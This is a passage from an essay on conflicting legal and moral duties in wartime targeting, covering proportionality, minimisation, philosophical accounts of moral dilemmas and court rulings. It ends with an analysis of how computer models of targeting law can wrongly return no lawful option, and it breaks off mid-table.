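A defender of last resort can avoid the conflict by adopting the reasonable version, which lets a state skip sanctions that would do more harm than war. Aloyo accepts that this version gives the right answer but calls it redundant, because proportionality already covers it. Whether it does depends on what proportionality includes. Aloyo uses a two-part rule from another article by Hurka, under which a policy's benefits must outweigh its harms, and a state must choose the least harmful policy that meets this condition. The second part is a necessity rule, though Aloyo treats it as part of proportionality. If proportionality is a stand-alone rule, as it is in Article 57, it cannot condemn the sanctions merely because the war would kill fewer people. Aloyo's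 argument is therefore a good objection to a fixed preference for peaceful means, but not to comparing the harm that different means would do.

Others would keep the preference for peace because war is unpredictable. Aloyo replies that a careful estimate of a war's chances and harms already includes this uncertainty. That is a good answer for a government that estimates honestly, but a government that wants a war may persuade itself that few people will die. A presumption against violence would guard against this, and it need not produce a deadlock if it can be rebutted by clear evidence that the peaceful policy would kill more people.

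Another reply is that some deaths under sanctions should count for less. A ruler under sanctions may divert food from civilians to the army, and some people would hold that ruler mainly responsible for the resulting deaths. Hurka discusses the same problem for troops who retreat into a city and draw fire onto its residents. He thinks neither intuitions about cases nor general principles settle whether the attacker may discount such deaths. If a discount is fair, the sanctions in Aloyo's example might not be the worse policy.

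### Merging necessity into proportionality

If a single rule covered both necessity and proportionality, the two could not conflict. Steinhoff has proposed merging the necessity condition for war into proportionality, and Uniacke argues against him. As she presents his view, choosing between two means already involves weighing values, and a means that is too unreliable is disproportionate for that reason.

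Uniacke replies with the case of children suffering from the heat in a locked car. A passer-by could break the window with someone's valuable antique club or with a brick. Using the club is proportionate, because damage to it is minor compared with rescuing the children, but it is unnecessary, because the brick would work just as well. If the car contained only wilting flowers, breaking the window would be disproportionate whatever the passer-by used. Steinhoff could say that using the club is disproportionate compared with using the brick. Uniacke thinks this compares the two tools with each other instead of comparing the damage with the rescue, without acknowledging the change.

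She also cites the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before anyone rescued them, but the court still refused to treat the killing as the lesser evil. In her terms, the killing met the necessity condition but not the proportionality condition.

Uniacke seems right that these are different faults. Someone who learns that an act is unnecessary should look for another means, but if the act is disproportionate, they may have to give up the aim. This does not show that the two rules need separate rankings of the options. Someone could rank the options on a single scale, as Hurka does, and still say which fault each rejected option has. The single scale would prevent a deadlock like case 2, though banned means would still have to be handled separately.

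### The all-or-nothing problem

If every option were wrong, a person would still have to choose one. Joe Horton's puzzle about rescue shows how morality can guide a choice even after an option has been judged wrong. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) proposes a solution to the puzzle.

Two children are in mortal danger. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. Horton combines these judgements with a principle that sounds obvious: if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It follows that if you are not going to save both children, you ought to let both die, which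 almost nobody would accept.

Horton's own solution allows you to save neither child if you are unwilling to lose your arms. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you can no longer use the sacrifice as an excuse, so you ought to save both, and if you don't save both, you ought to save one. Pummer sees two difficulties. The first is that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others could ever do more than duty requires, because being willing to make it would turn it into a duty. The second is that if two people keep their arms and save nobody, but only one of them was willing to make the sacrifice, only that person would have acted wrongly, which seems unfair.

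Pummer rejects the linking principle. In his main counterexample, you can save 100 children by pressing a button that will drop you into a pit of burning coals. A second button does the same and also prevents another child from losing a foot. It is permissible to press neither. Pressing the first button seems wrong, because the second would save the foot as well. Horton's principle then implies that if you won't press the second button, you ought to let 100 children die.

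He proposes *conditional permissions* instead. An act can be wrong and still be permissible given that you are not going to do some other act. Once the options you will not take are excluded, you are conditionally permitted to choose the morally best remaining option or any remaining option that was permissible from the start. If you will not save both children, you may save one, because that is the best remaining option, or save neither, because that was always permissible. Saving one is still wrong, since you could have saved both.

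Knowing that an act is wrong does not tell us how it ranks against other acts, and Pummer thinks a wrong act can even be morally better than a permissible one. Wrong acts can also be ranked against each other without becoming permissible. Pummer gives the example of someone who can murder brutally, murder gently or not murder at all. They ought not to murder, but if they are going to, they ought to do it gently. McMahan makes a similar claim about soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. If they are going to attack, and two attacks are equally likely to succeed, they ought to choose the one that harms fewer bystanders.

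The comparison fails in two ways. First, saving no one is permissible in the rescue case, so the rescuer can always avoid wrongdoing, but holding fire at the depot is wrong too once a duty to protect applies. Second, saving one child is wrong because the rescuer could permissibly save both, so a critic can tell the rescuer to do that. The adviser in case 1 cannot tell the commander to use the missile instead, because the missile is unlawful.

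Pummer's idea also suggests an argument about the comparison set. If the commander rules out the missile because it is disproportionate, the bomb may well be the best remaining option, which would make it conditionally permissible. It would be odd for the bomb to stay wrong merely because the commander obeyed the law about the missile. But Pummer would not let the commander treat the missile as if it did not exist. He points out that an option a person has decided against can still affect how we judge what they do instead. For example, giving up both your arms to save a child's left arm might be admirable if you could do nothing else. It could be deeply disrespectful to another child if the same sacrifice could have saved that child's life. Conditional permission is therefore not enough to justify the bomb outright, and the commander still needs a reason to leave an unlawful missile out of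 the comparison.

### A choice with no harmless option

Lazar describes a case in which an attacker is about to break your wrist while your foot is on a pressure pad. If you leave your foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If you lift it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Both harms are disproportionate to a broken wrist. Because it is physically impossible to do neither, every option breaks the proportionality rule even if you have no duty to act.

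Lifting your foot is clearly the better choice, and it passes Lazar's necessity test because leaving the foot in place would do more harm and protect you no better. Normally a defender can choose to do no harm, so the necessity test includes a comparison with doing nothing, and any harm that passes it must also be proportionate. On the pressure pad every option does harm, but Lazar still measures proportionality against a harmless option, so an act can be both necessary and disproportionate.

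Lazar considers two explanations. One is that self-defence only has to be necessary, so lifting your foot is ordinary self-defence. The other, which he prefers, is that proportionality still applies and neither act counts as justified self-defence, but you are required to lift your foot as the lesser evil. He thinks this fits better with the fact that putting someone in hospital for a year for the sake of a wrist seriously wrongs them.

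McMahan's distinctions help explain how an act can break the rule and still be the right thing to do. Harm is disproportionate in the narrow sense when it exceeds what the victim is liable to suffer. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan holds that such harm can still be permissible as the lesser evil, for instance if it prevents the same person from suffering something worse. Lifting your foot spares the attacker's life, so it could be permissible on this account. If so, both options on the pressure pad break the ordinary rule of proportionate self-defence, but only one is wrong all things considered.

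### Do genuine moral dilemmas exist?

A genuine moral dilemma would not have even that kind of solution. Whatever the person chose, they would act wrongly, all things considered. Some philosophers think this is logically impossible. Their argument begins with a person who has promised to be in two places at once:

1. The person ought to keep promise A.
2. The person ought to keep promise B.
3. The person cannot keep both.
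4. Oughts combine: if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both.
5. Ought implies can: if someone ought to do something, they are able to do it.

Since oughts combine, the person ought to keep both promises. Ought implies can, so the person can keep both, which contradicts the assumption that they cannot.

The same argument works for prohibitions. Suppose the commander ought not to drop the bomb, ought not to fire the missile and ought not to hold fire. If these requirements combine, the commander ought to avoid all three. If ought implies can, the commander must then be able to avoid all three, but there is no other option.

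Opponents of dilemmas avoid the contradiction by denying that the person actually ought to do both things. W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which are genuine moral considerations, from a person's actual duty, which depends on all the considerations together. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help accident victims has done what they ought to do, though the promise still mattered and they may owe the friend an explanation. On this view, even two equally strong duties do not create a dilemma, because the person has a duty to fulfil one or the other and may choose which.

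Defenders of dilemmas keep both oughts and reject one of the principles. Bernard Williams rejected the principle that oughts combine. Other evaluations do not combine either. For example, it may be desirable to marry one person and desirable to marry another without being desirable to marry both. This reply is less convincing for prohibitions. If someone ought not to lie and ought not to steal, it is hard to deny that they ought to do neither.

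Rejecting that principle is also not enough. Suppose that if someone ought to do something, they ought not to do anything that makes it impossible. Keeping promise B makes it impossible to keep promise A, so the person ought not to keep promise B, even though they also ought to keep it. Anyone who believes in dilemmas therefore has to deny that a duty to do something implies a duty not to make it impossible, or accept that a person can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

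Other defenders reject "ought implies can". A borrower who has gambled away the money still seems to owe the debt, although they cannot pay it. Opponents can reply that the borrower's obligation is now to apologise and repay whatever they can. An obligation that is impossible to meet can still be used to judge what happened, but not to decide what to do next.

People who have faced terrible choices often feel guilty even when they believe they chose correctly. Defenders take this guilt as evidence that the unfulfilled duty was real. It is weak evidence, because a person can have something to make up for without having acted wrongly. McMahan gives the example of someone who permissibly harms an innocent person to prevent a much greater harm. The act may still infringe a right, and the victim may be owed compensation. Logic does not settle the dispute, since each side can keep its view by giving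 up something plausible. But Ross's approach has the practical advantage that a decision-maker can always ask what they ought to do, all things considered, and expect an answer. One can accept his approach and still agree that every option at the depot breaks a legal or moral rule.

### Rules that are consistent but can conflict

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a conflict between rules does not prove that any of them is mistaken. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. Rules that are consistent in this sense can still conflict when circumstances in the actual world make it impossible to obey them together.

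She illustrated the point with a card game in which two players turn over their top cards. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results. But the cards might fall so that the rules never conflict, and the players could then finish the game. Similarly, a person can make two reasonable promises and be unable to keep both because a train is cancelled.

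Marcus also denied that ranking moral principles would remove every conflict. If identical twins are drowning and a rescuer can save only one, the principle that the rescuer should save each twin requires two rescues when only one is possible. Ranking can't help, because only one principle is involved. Ross's followers would answer that the rescuer's actual duty is to save one twin or the other.

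Her definition is easy to satisfy, because a set of rules counts as consistent even if people could obey all of them in only one very unlikely world. Proportionality, minimisation and a duty to protect are consistent in this sense, since an army could have a harmless way of stopping the depot's shells. The rules therefore don't logically contradict each other, but they may still be badly designed. The card players could avoid every conflict by agreeing that colour matters only when the numbers are equal, and the adviser in case 1 could avoid a conflict by comparing only lawful attacks.

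Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas arise less often, and this conclusion does not depend on her view of what dilemmas are. For an army, this might mean buying weapons that can destroy a depot without hitting the houses beside it, or helping residents leave before the shelling starts. A commander who could have prevented a dilemma may be to blame for it, even if they then make the best choice available.

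### Supreme emergency as moral tragedy

The most serious candidate for a real dilemma in the ethics of war is what Walzer calls a supreme emergency. Just war theory forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but some theorists allow an exception when nothing else could prevent an absolute catastrophe. As Hurka reports, Walzer thinks Britain faced such an emergency early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities was the only way of trying to prevent a Nazi victory. He denies that the United States faced one when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

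Brian Orend, in *The Morality of War* (2006), denies that such an emergency makes it right to kill civilians. He calls it a moral tragedy. The state may leave its people to massacre or enslavement if it respects the ban and commits murder if it breaks it, and Orend thinks neither course is morally justified. He expects that a state in this position will do what it must to survive, and he treats that as a matter of prudence. He still sets conditions, including that the state must have tried everything else, have a reasonable chance of success and explain publicly what it intends to do. Meeting these conditions may help to excuse the attacks but does not make them right.

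This view has an advantage over a plain exception to the ban. A government that thinks an emergency permits it to bomb cities may look for reasons to believe it is in one, and afterwards it may see no need to answer for the victims. On Orend's account, the victims' relatives can still say the state wronged them.

But it is a tragedy in Orend's sense only if the state also does wrong by respecting the ban. A state has a duty to protect its people, but it does not follow that this duty extends to murdering other people's children. A parent has a duty to save a dying child, but does not fail in that duty by refusing to kill a stranger for the organs the child needs. If the duty to protect covers only permissible means, a state that respects the ban has not wronged its citizens, even if it loses everything. Orend's view holds only if the duty is so strong that a state does wrong by refusing to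 commit murder, which is doubtful.

The depot is a harder case, because the heavy bomb is aimed at a military target and its expected civilian harm is not excessive. A duty to protect could more plausibly require bombing the depot than massacring civilians. If it does, the rule that forbids the bomb merely because an unlawful missile exists seems to be the one that should give way.

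## What courts and legal scholars do with conflicting duties

At the depot, minimisation seemed to be the rule that should give way, but a legal adviser cannot ignore a rule just because it seems weaker. Before accepting that nobody can obey both of two conflicting rules, lawyers try standard methods for deciding which one prevails.

### The ordinary tools

Some of these methods are maxims that lawyers still call by their Latin names:

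- Higher law (*lex superior*): a constitution prevails over a statute.
- Later law (*lex posterior*): a newer rule prevails over an older one of the same rank.
- More specific law (*lex specialis*): a rule made for a particular situation prevails over a general one.

Lawyers also use harmonising interpretation, reading one rule in the light of another so that people can obey both. The International Court of Justice did this in *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996), an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some states had argued that environmental treaties ruled these weapons out. The Court held that a state must consider environmental damage when it judges whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, but it did not believe that states had meant the treaties to take away their right to defend themselves.

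The maxims are little use within Article 57. States adopted all its clauses together, so none has a higher rank or later date than the others, and neither minimisation nor proportionality is a special case of the other. Harmonising interpretation can still resolve case 1, because an adviser can read minimisation as comparing only lawful attacks. To harmonise the rules in case 2, the adviser would have to weaken one of the two comparisons. The maxims are also for choosing between two rules, so they cannot help when both duties come from a single rule, as with Marcus's drowning twins.

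Conflicts are harder to resolve in international law because it has no central legislature and, apart from the UN Charter and a few rules that no treaty may override, little formal hierarchy. Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, argues that the maxims favoring later and more specific law apply only to rules on the same subject matter. Lawyers often take this to mean rules that cover the same facts, but Yip thinks it should mean rules with the same purpose, because otherwise there is no reason to infer that the lawmakers intended one to replace the other.

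Yip's example is copyright in photographs of space. Suppose one treaty protects works of art for 50 years, and another protects publications of space data for 40. If both aim to encourage art, the later treaty may show that states changed their minds about how long protection should last. If the second treaty instead aims to help space exploration, its date does not show which aim states consider more important, and states would have to settle that question politically.

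On this view, the maxims might settle a conflict between two rules that both limit the harm attackers do to civilians. They would help less when limiting harm to the people near the depot conflicts with protecting the people its shells are hitting. Yip warns that the broader the shared purpose, the less it shows about which rule the lawmakers wanted to prevail, so it would help little to say that both rules serve human welfare.

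### Jeutner's legal dilemmas

Lawyers usually treat a conflict that survives these tools as a problem they have yet to solve. Valentin Jeutner's book *Irresolvable Norm Conflicts in International Law* (2017) argues that some conflicts have no legal solution and that courts should say so. He defines a *legal dilemma* as an irresolvable and unavoidable conflict between legal norms, in which obeying or applying one norm necessarily impairs another unduly. *Legal dilemmas* (2019), Lea Wisken's review of the book on Völkerrechtsblog, gives the example of a ship's captain who is equally far from several drowning people. The captain has a duty to each of them but cannot save them all.

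The terms "unavoidable" and "irresolvable" are both broad. A conflict counts as unavoidable even if someone could have avoided it but did not, so a captain whose bad steering caused the accident still faces a dilemma. A conflict counts as irresolvable if the ordinary tools, such as maxims, either cannot resolve it or should not be used to resolve it. Whether a dilemma exists is therefore partly a value judgement, since two lawyers might agree on all the rules and facts and still disagree about whether a maxim should settle the matter.

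Jeutner rejects three ways a court might respond to such a conflict. One is to declare a *non liquet*, meaning that the law gives no answer. This seems a poor description of the captain's position, since the law gives him several clear duties. Another is to create a new rule. Jeutner accepts that judges may develop the law in other cases, but in *Dilemmatic Discomfort* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), his reply to his critics, he argues that lawmakers rather than judges should remedy harsh dilemmas. For example, states could replace duties to achieve a rescue at sea with duties to make a reasonable effort. Article 58 already works like this.

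He also rejects balancing, in which a judge weighs the two norms and lets one prevail. He objects to looking for one right answer at all costs, and thinks that forcing every case into lawful or unlawful can make it harder for law to settle disputes peacefully. His alternative, which he sets out in *The Decision of a Legal Dilemma*, the third part of the book, has three steps:

1. A court declares that a dilemma exists.
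2. The sovereign actor, usually a state, decides which norm to follow.
3. That actor accepts responsibility for breaking the other norm, which may mean paying compensation.

The decision sets no precedent, and Jeutner invites courts to be merciful when they hold the actor to account.

This division of labour leaves a political choice to people who are politically accountable for it. However, the court may be unable to declare the dilemma. Wisken points out that the dispute settlement body of the World Trade Organization has no power over rules made elsewhere, so it could not declare a dilemma between a trade rule and a health rule. For a commander under fire, no court will rule in time. In practice the commander's legal adviser would have to identify the dilemma, and a court might later disagree.

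In his review *Irresolvable Norm Conflicts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), Rostam Neuwirth asks whether the book's title is an oxymoron. He is largely favourable, but he thinks every conflict can be solved and blames the trouble partly on law's insistence that everything is either lawful or unlawful. He urges lawyers to consider logics with more than two values. He notes, for example, that some new products are both food and medicine, while regulators treat these as separate categories.

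A graded classification might well help with such products, because a regulator can write intermediate rules for them. It would help the commander less, because the commander must either drop the heavy bomb or not. An adviser could describe the bomb as lawful to some degree, which might be more informative than a yes or no, but the commander would still face the same choice. Neuwirth's proposal changes how lawyers describe a conflict, but someone would still need to decide how lawful an act must be before a person may do it.

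### When two rules count as conflicting

Whether a case is a dilemma also depends on the definition of conflict. On the strict definition, two rules conflict only if nobody can comply with both, as when one commands an act that the other prohibits. The broader definition, which Yip reports most scholars prefer, also includes a clash between a prohibition and a permission. If one treaty permits a state to restrict imports and another prohibits this, the state can comply with both by not restricting them, but it then can't use its permission.

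Yip thinks both definitions rely too much on the wording of the rules. The UN Charter forbids a state from invading and occupying its neighbour. The law of armed conflict requires every occupier, even an unlawful one, to restore public order and safety as far as possible, which may require force. The Charter therefore prohibits force that the law of occupation requires. This meets the strict definition of a conflict, but lawyers rarely call it one. An unlawful occupier breaks the Charter even if it keeps order, and if it lets looters kill people, it also breaks the law of occupation.

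Yip concludes that rules conflict only when people experience them, in context, as incompatible, meaning that they should not both apply with the same force. This definition explains why lawyers are content to apply both rules to the occupier. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because the occupying commander cannot comply with both today. An adviser needs to know whether any available option satisfies every rule, and the strict definition comes closer to that question.

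On that definition, much depends on whether abstaining counts as compliance. Three courts have faced versions of this problem, and they treated abstaining differently.

### Nuclear weapons in self-defence

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, without reference to a particular war. Under the UN Charter, a state may defend itself against an armed attack, and the Court held that proportionality in self-defence might not exclude nuclear weapons in every case. But a state defending itself must also obey the law of armed conflict, which bans methods that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets.

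Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon might cause few civilian casualties if used against warships on the high seas. Opponents replied that nobody could confine the blast, heat and radiation to lawful targets. The Court noted that none of the states defending limited use had specified which circumstances would justify it, or addressed whether it would tend to escalate.

The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the President's casting vote decided the result. The seven opponents had different reasons for objecting. Three had also voted against the Court's finding that there is no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, which the other four had supported. *Nuclear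 Weapons, International Law and the World Court* notes that all fourteen judges wrote separately.

This is weak evidence for a legal dilemma, although it looks like a declaration that the law gives no answer. The Court attributed its uncertainty to the state of the law and the limited facts before it. It may have been unsure what the rules required in such a case, which is different from finding that two clear rules conflict.

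More importantly, the Court described self-defence as a right. A state that refuses to launch may be destroyed, but it breaks none of the rules the Court discussed. Jeutner uses this choice as an example of a dilemma, and it qualifies because his definition includes the impairment of a right. But the state can still meet all the requirements by not launching. They would conflict only if the state had a duty to defend its people and that duty extended to using nuclear weapons.

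Wisken uses the same example to object to Jeutner's scheme. She argues that a government that launches may receive mercy from a court, while one that gives up its right of self-defence must bear the consequences, if it survives. She concludes that the scheme encourages decision-makers to favour their rights over their duties. This is a fair criticism of the promise of mercy, though a government facing destruction would probably have a strong motive to launch even if it expected no mercy.

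The Court also stated that an already unlawful weapon does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose. This principle fits the screening step for the banned agent in case 1, although the Court was not discussing how to compare weapons. If even self-defence cannot make a banned agent lawful, it is hard to see why the agent should count as an alternative the commander ought to have used.

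### Hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man took over a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. The authorities evacuated the city centre and sent a police helicopter and two fighter jets to follow him. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, but only if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

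Six people who often flew complained that the law allowed the state to kill innocent passengers. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). The state had two conflicting constitutional duties, to protect the people on the ground from attack and to respect the lives and dignity of the people on board.

The Court held that shooting down the passengers to save others would treat them as mere objects of a rescue operation. It rejected several arguments for an exception:

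- Passengers consent to the risk when they board. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers will die anyway. The Court replied that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure of the outcome.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. In the Court's view, this denies that they are human beings.
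- The state must protect the people on the ground. The Court accepted that this duty could sometimes leave only one effective means, but held that the state may use only means "compatible with the Constitution".

The last reply removes the conflict between the two duties. If the duty to protect covers only lawful means, it cannot require an act that the constitution forbids, so a government does not breach it by not shooting. The government must still do whatever it lawfully can, which in Frankfurt included clearing the buildings.

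The Court relied on the difference between failing to protect people and killing them. It said that by shooting down the plane, the state would both deny the passengers its protection and interfere directly with their lives. But to the people in the tower, the government's decision not to shoot is as deadly as the hijacker's plan. Someone who thinks a state is equally responsible for deaths it causes and deaths it fails to prevent will not find the Court's distinction convincing.

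The ruling was different for an aircraft carrying only attackers. The Court applied the four-step test of constitutional review and found that shooting down such an aircraft could satisfy every step, partly because the attackers could end the danger themselves by giving up their plan. The Court still struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament lacked the power to enact it.

Lepsius, in a commentary on the judgment, says the Court clearly ruled that security may not override the lives of individuals. That is right for the law the Court was reviewing, but the Court left open whether people might have to sacrifice themselves to prevent the destruction of the state itself, and the case concerned the use of the armed forces outside war.

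The law of armed conflict accepts some incidental civilian deaths, so the Court's reasoning about dignity does not directly apply to the depot. Its reasoning about the duty to protect could apply, because any duty a commander has to stop the shells may likewise be limited to lawful means.

### A label that nobody could change

In December 2004 a doctor prescribed the painkiller Clinoril for Karen Bartlett's sore shoulder, and her pharmacist gave her a generic version, sulindac. The drug caused a rare reaction that destroyed about 60 per cent of her skin and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury awarded her more than $21 million against the manufacturer, which appealed, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013).

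New Hampshire law required the manufacturer of sulindac to make the drug reasonably safe, either by changing the design or by strengthening the warnings. The company could not change the design, because federal law required a generic drug to match the original and the molecule was too simple to alter. Federal law also barred the company from changing the label. The lower court thought the company could still have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug.

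The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. Under the US Constitution, state law gives way to federal law when a company cannot comply with both. The majority held that the company did not have to "cease acting altogether" to avoid a conflict. If it did, the doctrine would be almost meaningless, since a company can nearly always escape conflicting rules by leaving the market. The state rule therefore had no effect, and Bartlett lost her award.

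The majority used avocados as an example. If federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7 per cent oil, and California banned those with less than 8 per cent, the Court would call it impossible to comply with both laws, even though a grower could do so by selling no avocados in California.

Justice Breyer disagreed. He thought it was literally possible to obey both laws, because the company could leave New Hampshire or pay the damages. He accepted that forcing a valuable drug off the market might defeat the purpose of a federal law, in which case state law would have to give way, but he saw no convincing evidence of this for sulindac.

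Breyer is right that a company can logically comply with both rules by leaving the market, since selling nothing breaks neither. Paying damages is a less convincing form of compliance, because people ordinarily pay damages for having broken a duty.

The majority asked instead whether two governments had imposed incompatible rules on the same activity, so it assumed that the activity would continue. It set aside cases where a law requires a company to withdraw its product, and said its reasoning applied at least where a state weighs a product's harms and benefits instead of directly banning its sale.

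The American rule determines which government's law prevails, and it assumes that a business may keep trading. An adviser should not apply that assumption to targeting. Article 57 does not presume that an attack may go ahead, so not attacking still counts as compliance unless another rule forbids it.

### How criminal law treats the person who had to choose

German criminal law has unusually detailed rules for people who could not meet every duty. When a person has two duties to act but can fulfil only one, lawyers call this a *collision of duties*. A father who can reach only one of his two drowning children acts lawfully if he saves either. If he saves neither, it is no defence that he could not have saved both. When one duty is more important than the other, the person must fulfil the more important one.

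The same reasoning would probably clear the captain with several people in the water, but under Jeutner's scheme the captain might have to compensate the relatives of those who drowned. The German approach seems fairer to someone who had no better choice, and a state could still compensate the relatives without treating the captain as a wrongdoer.

A clash between a duty to act and a prohibition is harder. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code treats necessity as a *justification*, so a person who does harm to avert an immediate danger acts lawfully if the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm. German lawyers generally refuse to weigh lives by number, so on the usual view this section would not justify shooting down a passenger airliner, even to save thousands of people.

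Section 35 covers necessity as an *excuse*. The act remains unlawful, but the person is not to blame if they did it to save themselves or someone close to them from a danger to life, limb or liberty. The section would not protect a fighter pilot who shot down an aircraft to save strangers, though some scholars would allow such a pilot an unwritten excuse. Parliament may not authorise the shooting, but the Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who did it anyway, so the pilot might still escape punishment.

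In other cases, courts have convicted people who acted in desperate situations, but the penalty was reduced. The court in Dudley and Stephens sentenced the two shipwrecked sailors to death for murder, but the Crown commuted the sentences to six months in prison. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier, told the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that he had joined in a massacre because his superiors would otherwise have killed him. In 1997 the judges held by three to two that duress could not be a complete defence to killing innocent people, although it could reduce his sentence. The later statute of the International Criminal Court allows duress as a defence under strict conditions and does not exclude killing.

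None of this settles which option a commander should choose. An excuse depends on the pressure a particular person was under, and it implies that the act was wrong. If an adviser assured a defence minister in advance that a court would excuse a shooting, the minister might treat the assurance as permission. Under German law, the adviser could also be punished for helping with an unlawful act, even if the person who carried it out has an excuse.

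A justification means an act is permitted, but it offers little guidance in the hardest cases. Section 34 applies only when one interest clearly outweighs the other. When two duties are equal, the father may save either child.

Avoiding conviction does not prove that a commander acted lawfully, either. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, expected civilian harm makes an attack on a military target a war crime only if that harm is *clearly* excessive, and there is no separate crime of failing to minimise harm. A commander who dropped the heavy bomb in case 1 could therefore breach the minimisation rule without committing a crime under the statute, though the state would still be responsible for the breach.

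### Whether the law of armed conflict can forbid abstaining

The law of armed conflict can forbid doing nothing. An occupier must restore order, each side must search for the wounded, and commanders must prevent and stop violations by their own troops. People can usually fulfil these duties without launching an attack. The duties also tend to have built-in limits, as the occupier's duty and Article 58 do.

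The harder question is whether such a duty could ever require an attack that other rules prohibit. In 2007, the International Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. It held that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, but only within the limits of international law. If even the duty to prevent genocide has this limit, the vaguer duties in Article 58 probably do too. The German judges limited the state's duty to protect in the same way.

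The law of armed conflict therefore probably never makes both attacking and holding fire unlawful for a commander. If every attack on the depot is unlawful, the commander may hold fire but must still do whatever else is feasible to protect the people being shelled.

A national law or a military order could impose a stricter duty to stop the shells by any means. A state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty, so international law would still require the commander to hold fire. But that might not protect the commander from a national court that applied the stricter duty, in which case the commander would have no lawful option.

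A duty to protect extends only to lawful means, but the Federal Constitutional Court recognised that it can require a particular measure when no other would be effective. If the heavy bomb is lawful once the adviser excludes the unlawful missile as an alternative, and nothing else can protect the residents, a commander with such a duty may have to use the bomb. An adviser who wrongly reported the bomb as unlawful would then be advising the commander to breach that duty.

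## What computer models of targeting law do when every option fails

Software could also wrongly report the heavy bomb as unlawful, and would do so every time if the error were in its formulas. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early design for putting such rules into a machine, an "ethical governor" that would check each lethal action a military robot planned and block any that broke its constraints. A robot with such a veto can always comply by not firing. Comparative rules are harder to program because the software also needs information about the commander's other options.

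Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, describe a hypothetical system that does compare options. They contrast it with a 2012 paper by Arkin and colleagues, which focused on moral rather than legal rules and offered no way to connect them to machine learning. Their own system can use machine learning to estimate an attack's effects, but it applies the law through explicit formulas, so a person can check why it rejected an option. A commander could delegate all the tests to it or only one, and would remain legally responsible either way.

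### The model step by step

1. The system uses intelligence reports to generate a list of options, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method.
2. It removes options aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining option and their probabilities.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and civilian welfare, then averages the scores by probability. For example, a bomb with an 80 per cent chance of an advantage of 12 and a 20 per cent chance of 2 has an expected advantage of 10.
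5. It applies five tests to the options.
6. It keeps the options that pass all five and ranks them by military advantage.

The five tests are:

- Article 57(3): no other option has the same advantage and a better result for civilians.
- Proportionality: the harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage.
- Minimisation: no other option has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- Goal: the option reaches every minimum the commander has set, for instance for military advantage or ground gained.
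- Treaties: the option does not involve a banned weapon or a banned use of a lawful one.

The fourth test is not a legal rule, although Zurek and his co-authors call all five "legal tests". An attack that achieves less than the commander wanted may still be lawful.

Zurek and colleagues conclude that if no option passes all five tests, no attack can both meet the military goals and comply with the law. They do not say what the commander should do next. The model does not include holding fire as an option, since every option has a target and a weapon. It also contains no duty to protect anyone, so the failure of every option cannot show that holding fire would be unlawful too.

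### Where an empty result can come from

Sometimes the conclusion is correct, for example when every attack is disproportionate and the commander has no lawful one. But the model can return an empty result when a lawyer would approve one of the attacks, because the minimisation test compares each option with all the others, including those that fail another test.

Only the option with the best ratio passes minimisation, unless there is a tie. If that option fails any other test, no option remains, however good the second-best option is.

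The proportionality test and the Article 57(3) test cannot cause a false empty result if the proportionality test sets a maximum ratio of harm to advantage. If any option is proportionate, the one with the lowest ratio is too. That option also passes the Article 57(3) test, because an option with the same advantage and less harm would have a lower ratio. Removing unlawful targets cannot cause a false empty result either, because the model does this before it predicts any results. Only the treaty test and the goal test could therefore cause one.

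In case 1, the treaty test leaves the commander with an empty list. The banned chemical agent beats the heavy bomb on ratio but then fails the treaty test, and the bomb has already failed minimisation. Kwik and colleagues note that banned weapons should rarely reach this stage, because reviewers ought to reject them before an army adopts them. A more realistic case is a weapon that an army may use in open country but not in a town. The army would own it lawfully, and the system could easily list it as an option for an attack on the depot.

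The goal test can cause the same problem when every weapon is lawful. Suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 5. Option C, a small drone strike, has an advantage of 2 and a harm of 0.2. Option A, the heavy bomb, has an advantage of 10 and a harm that is now 4. The proportionality threshold is still 0.6.

| Test | C, the drone strike | A, the heavy bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | Pass | Pass |
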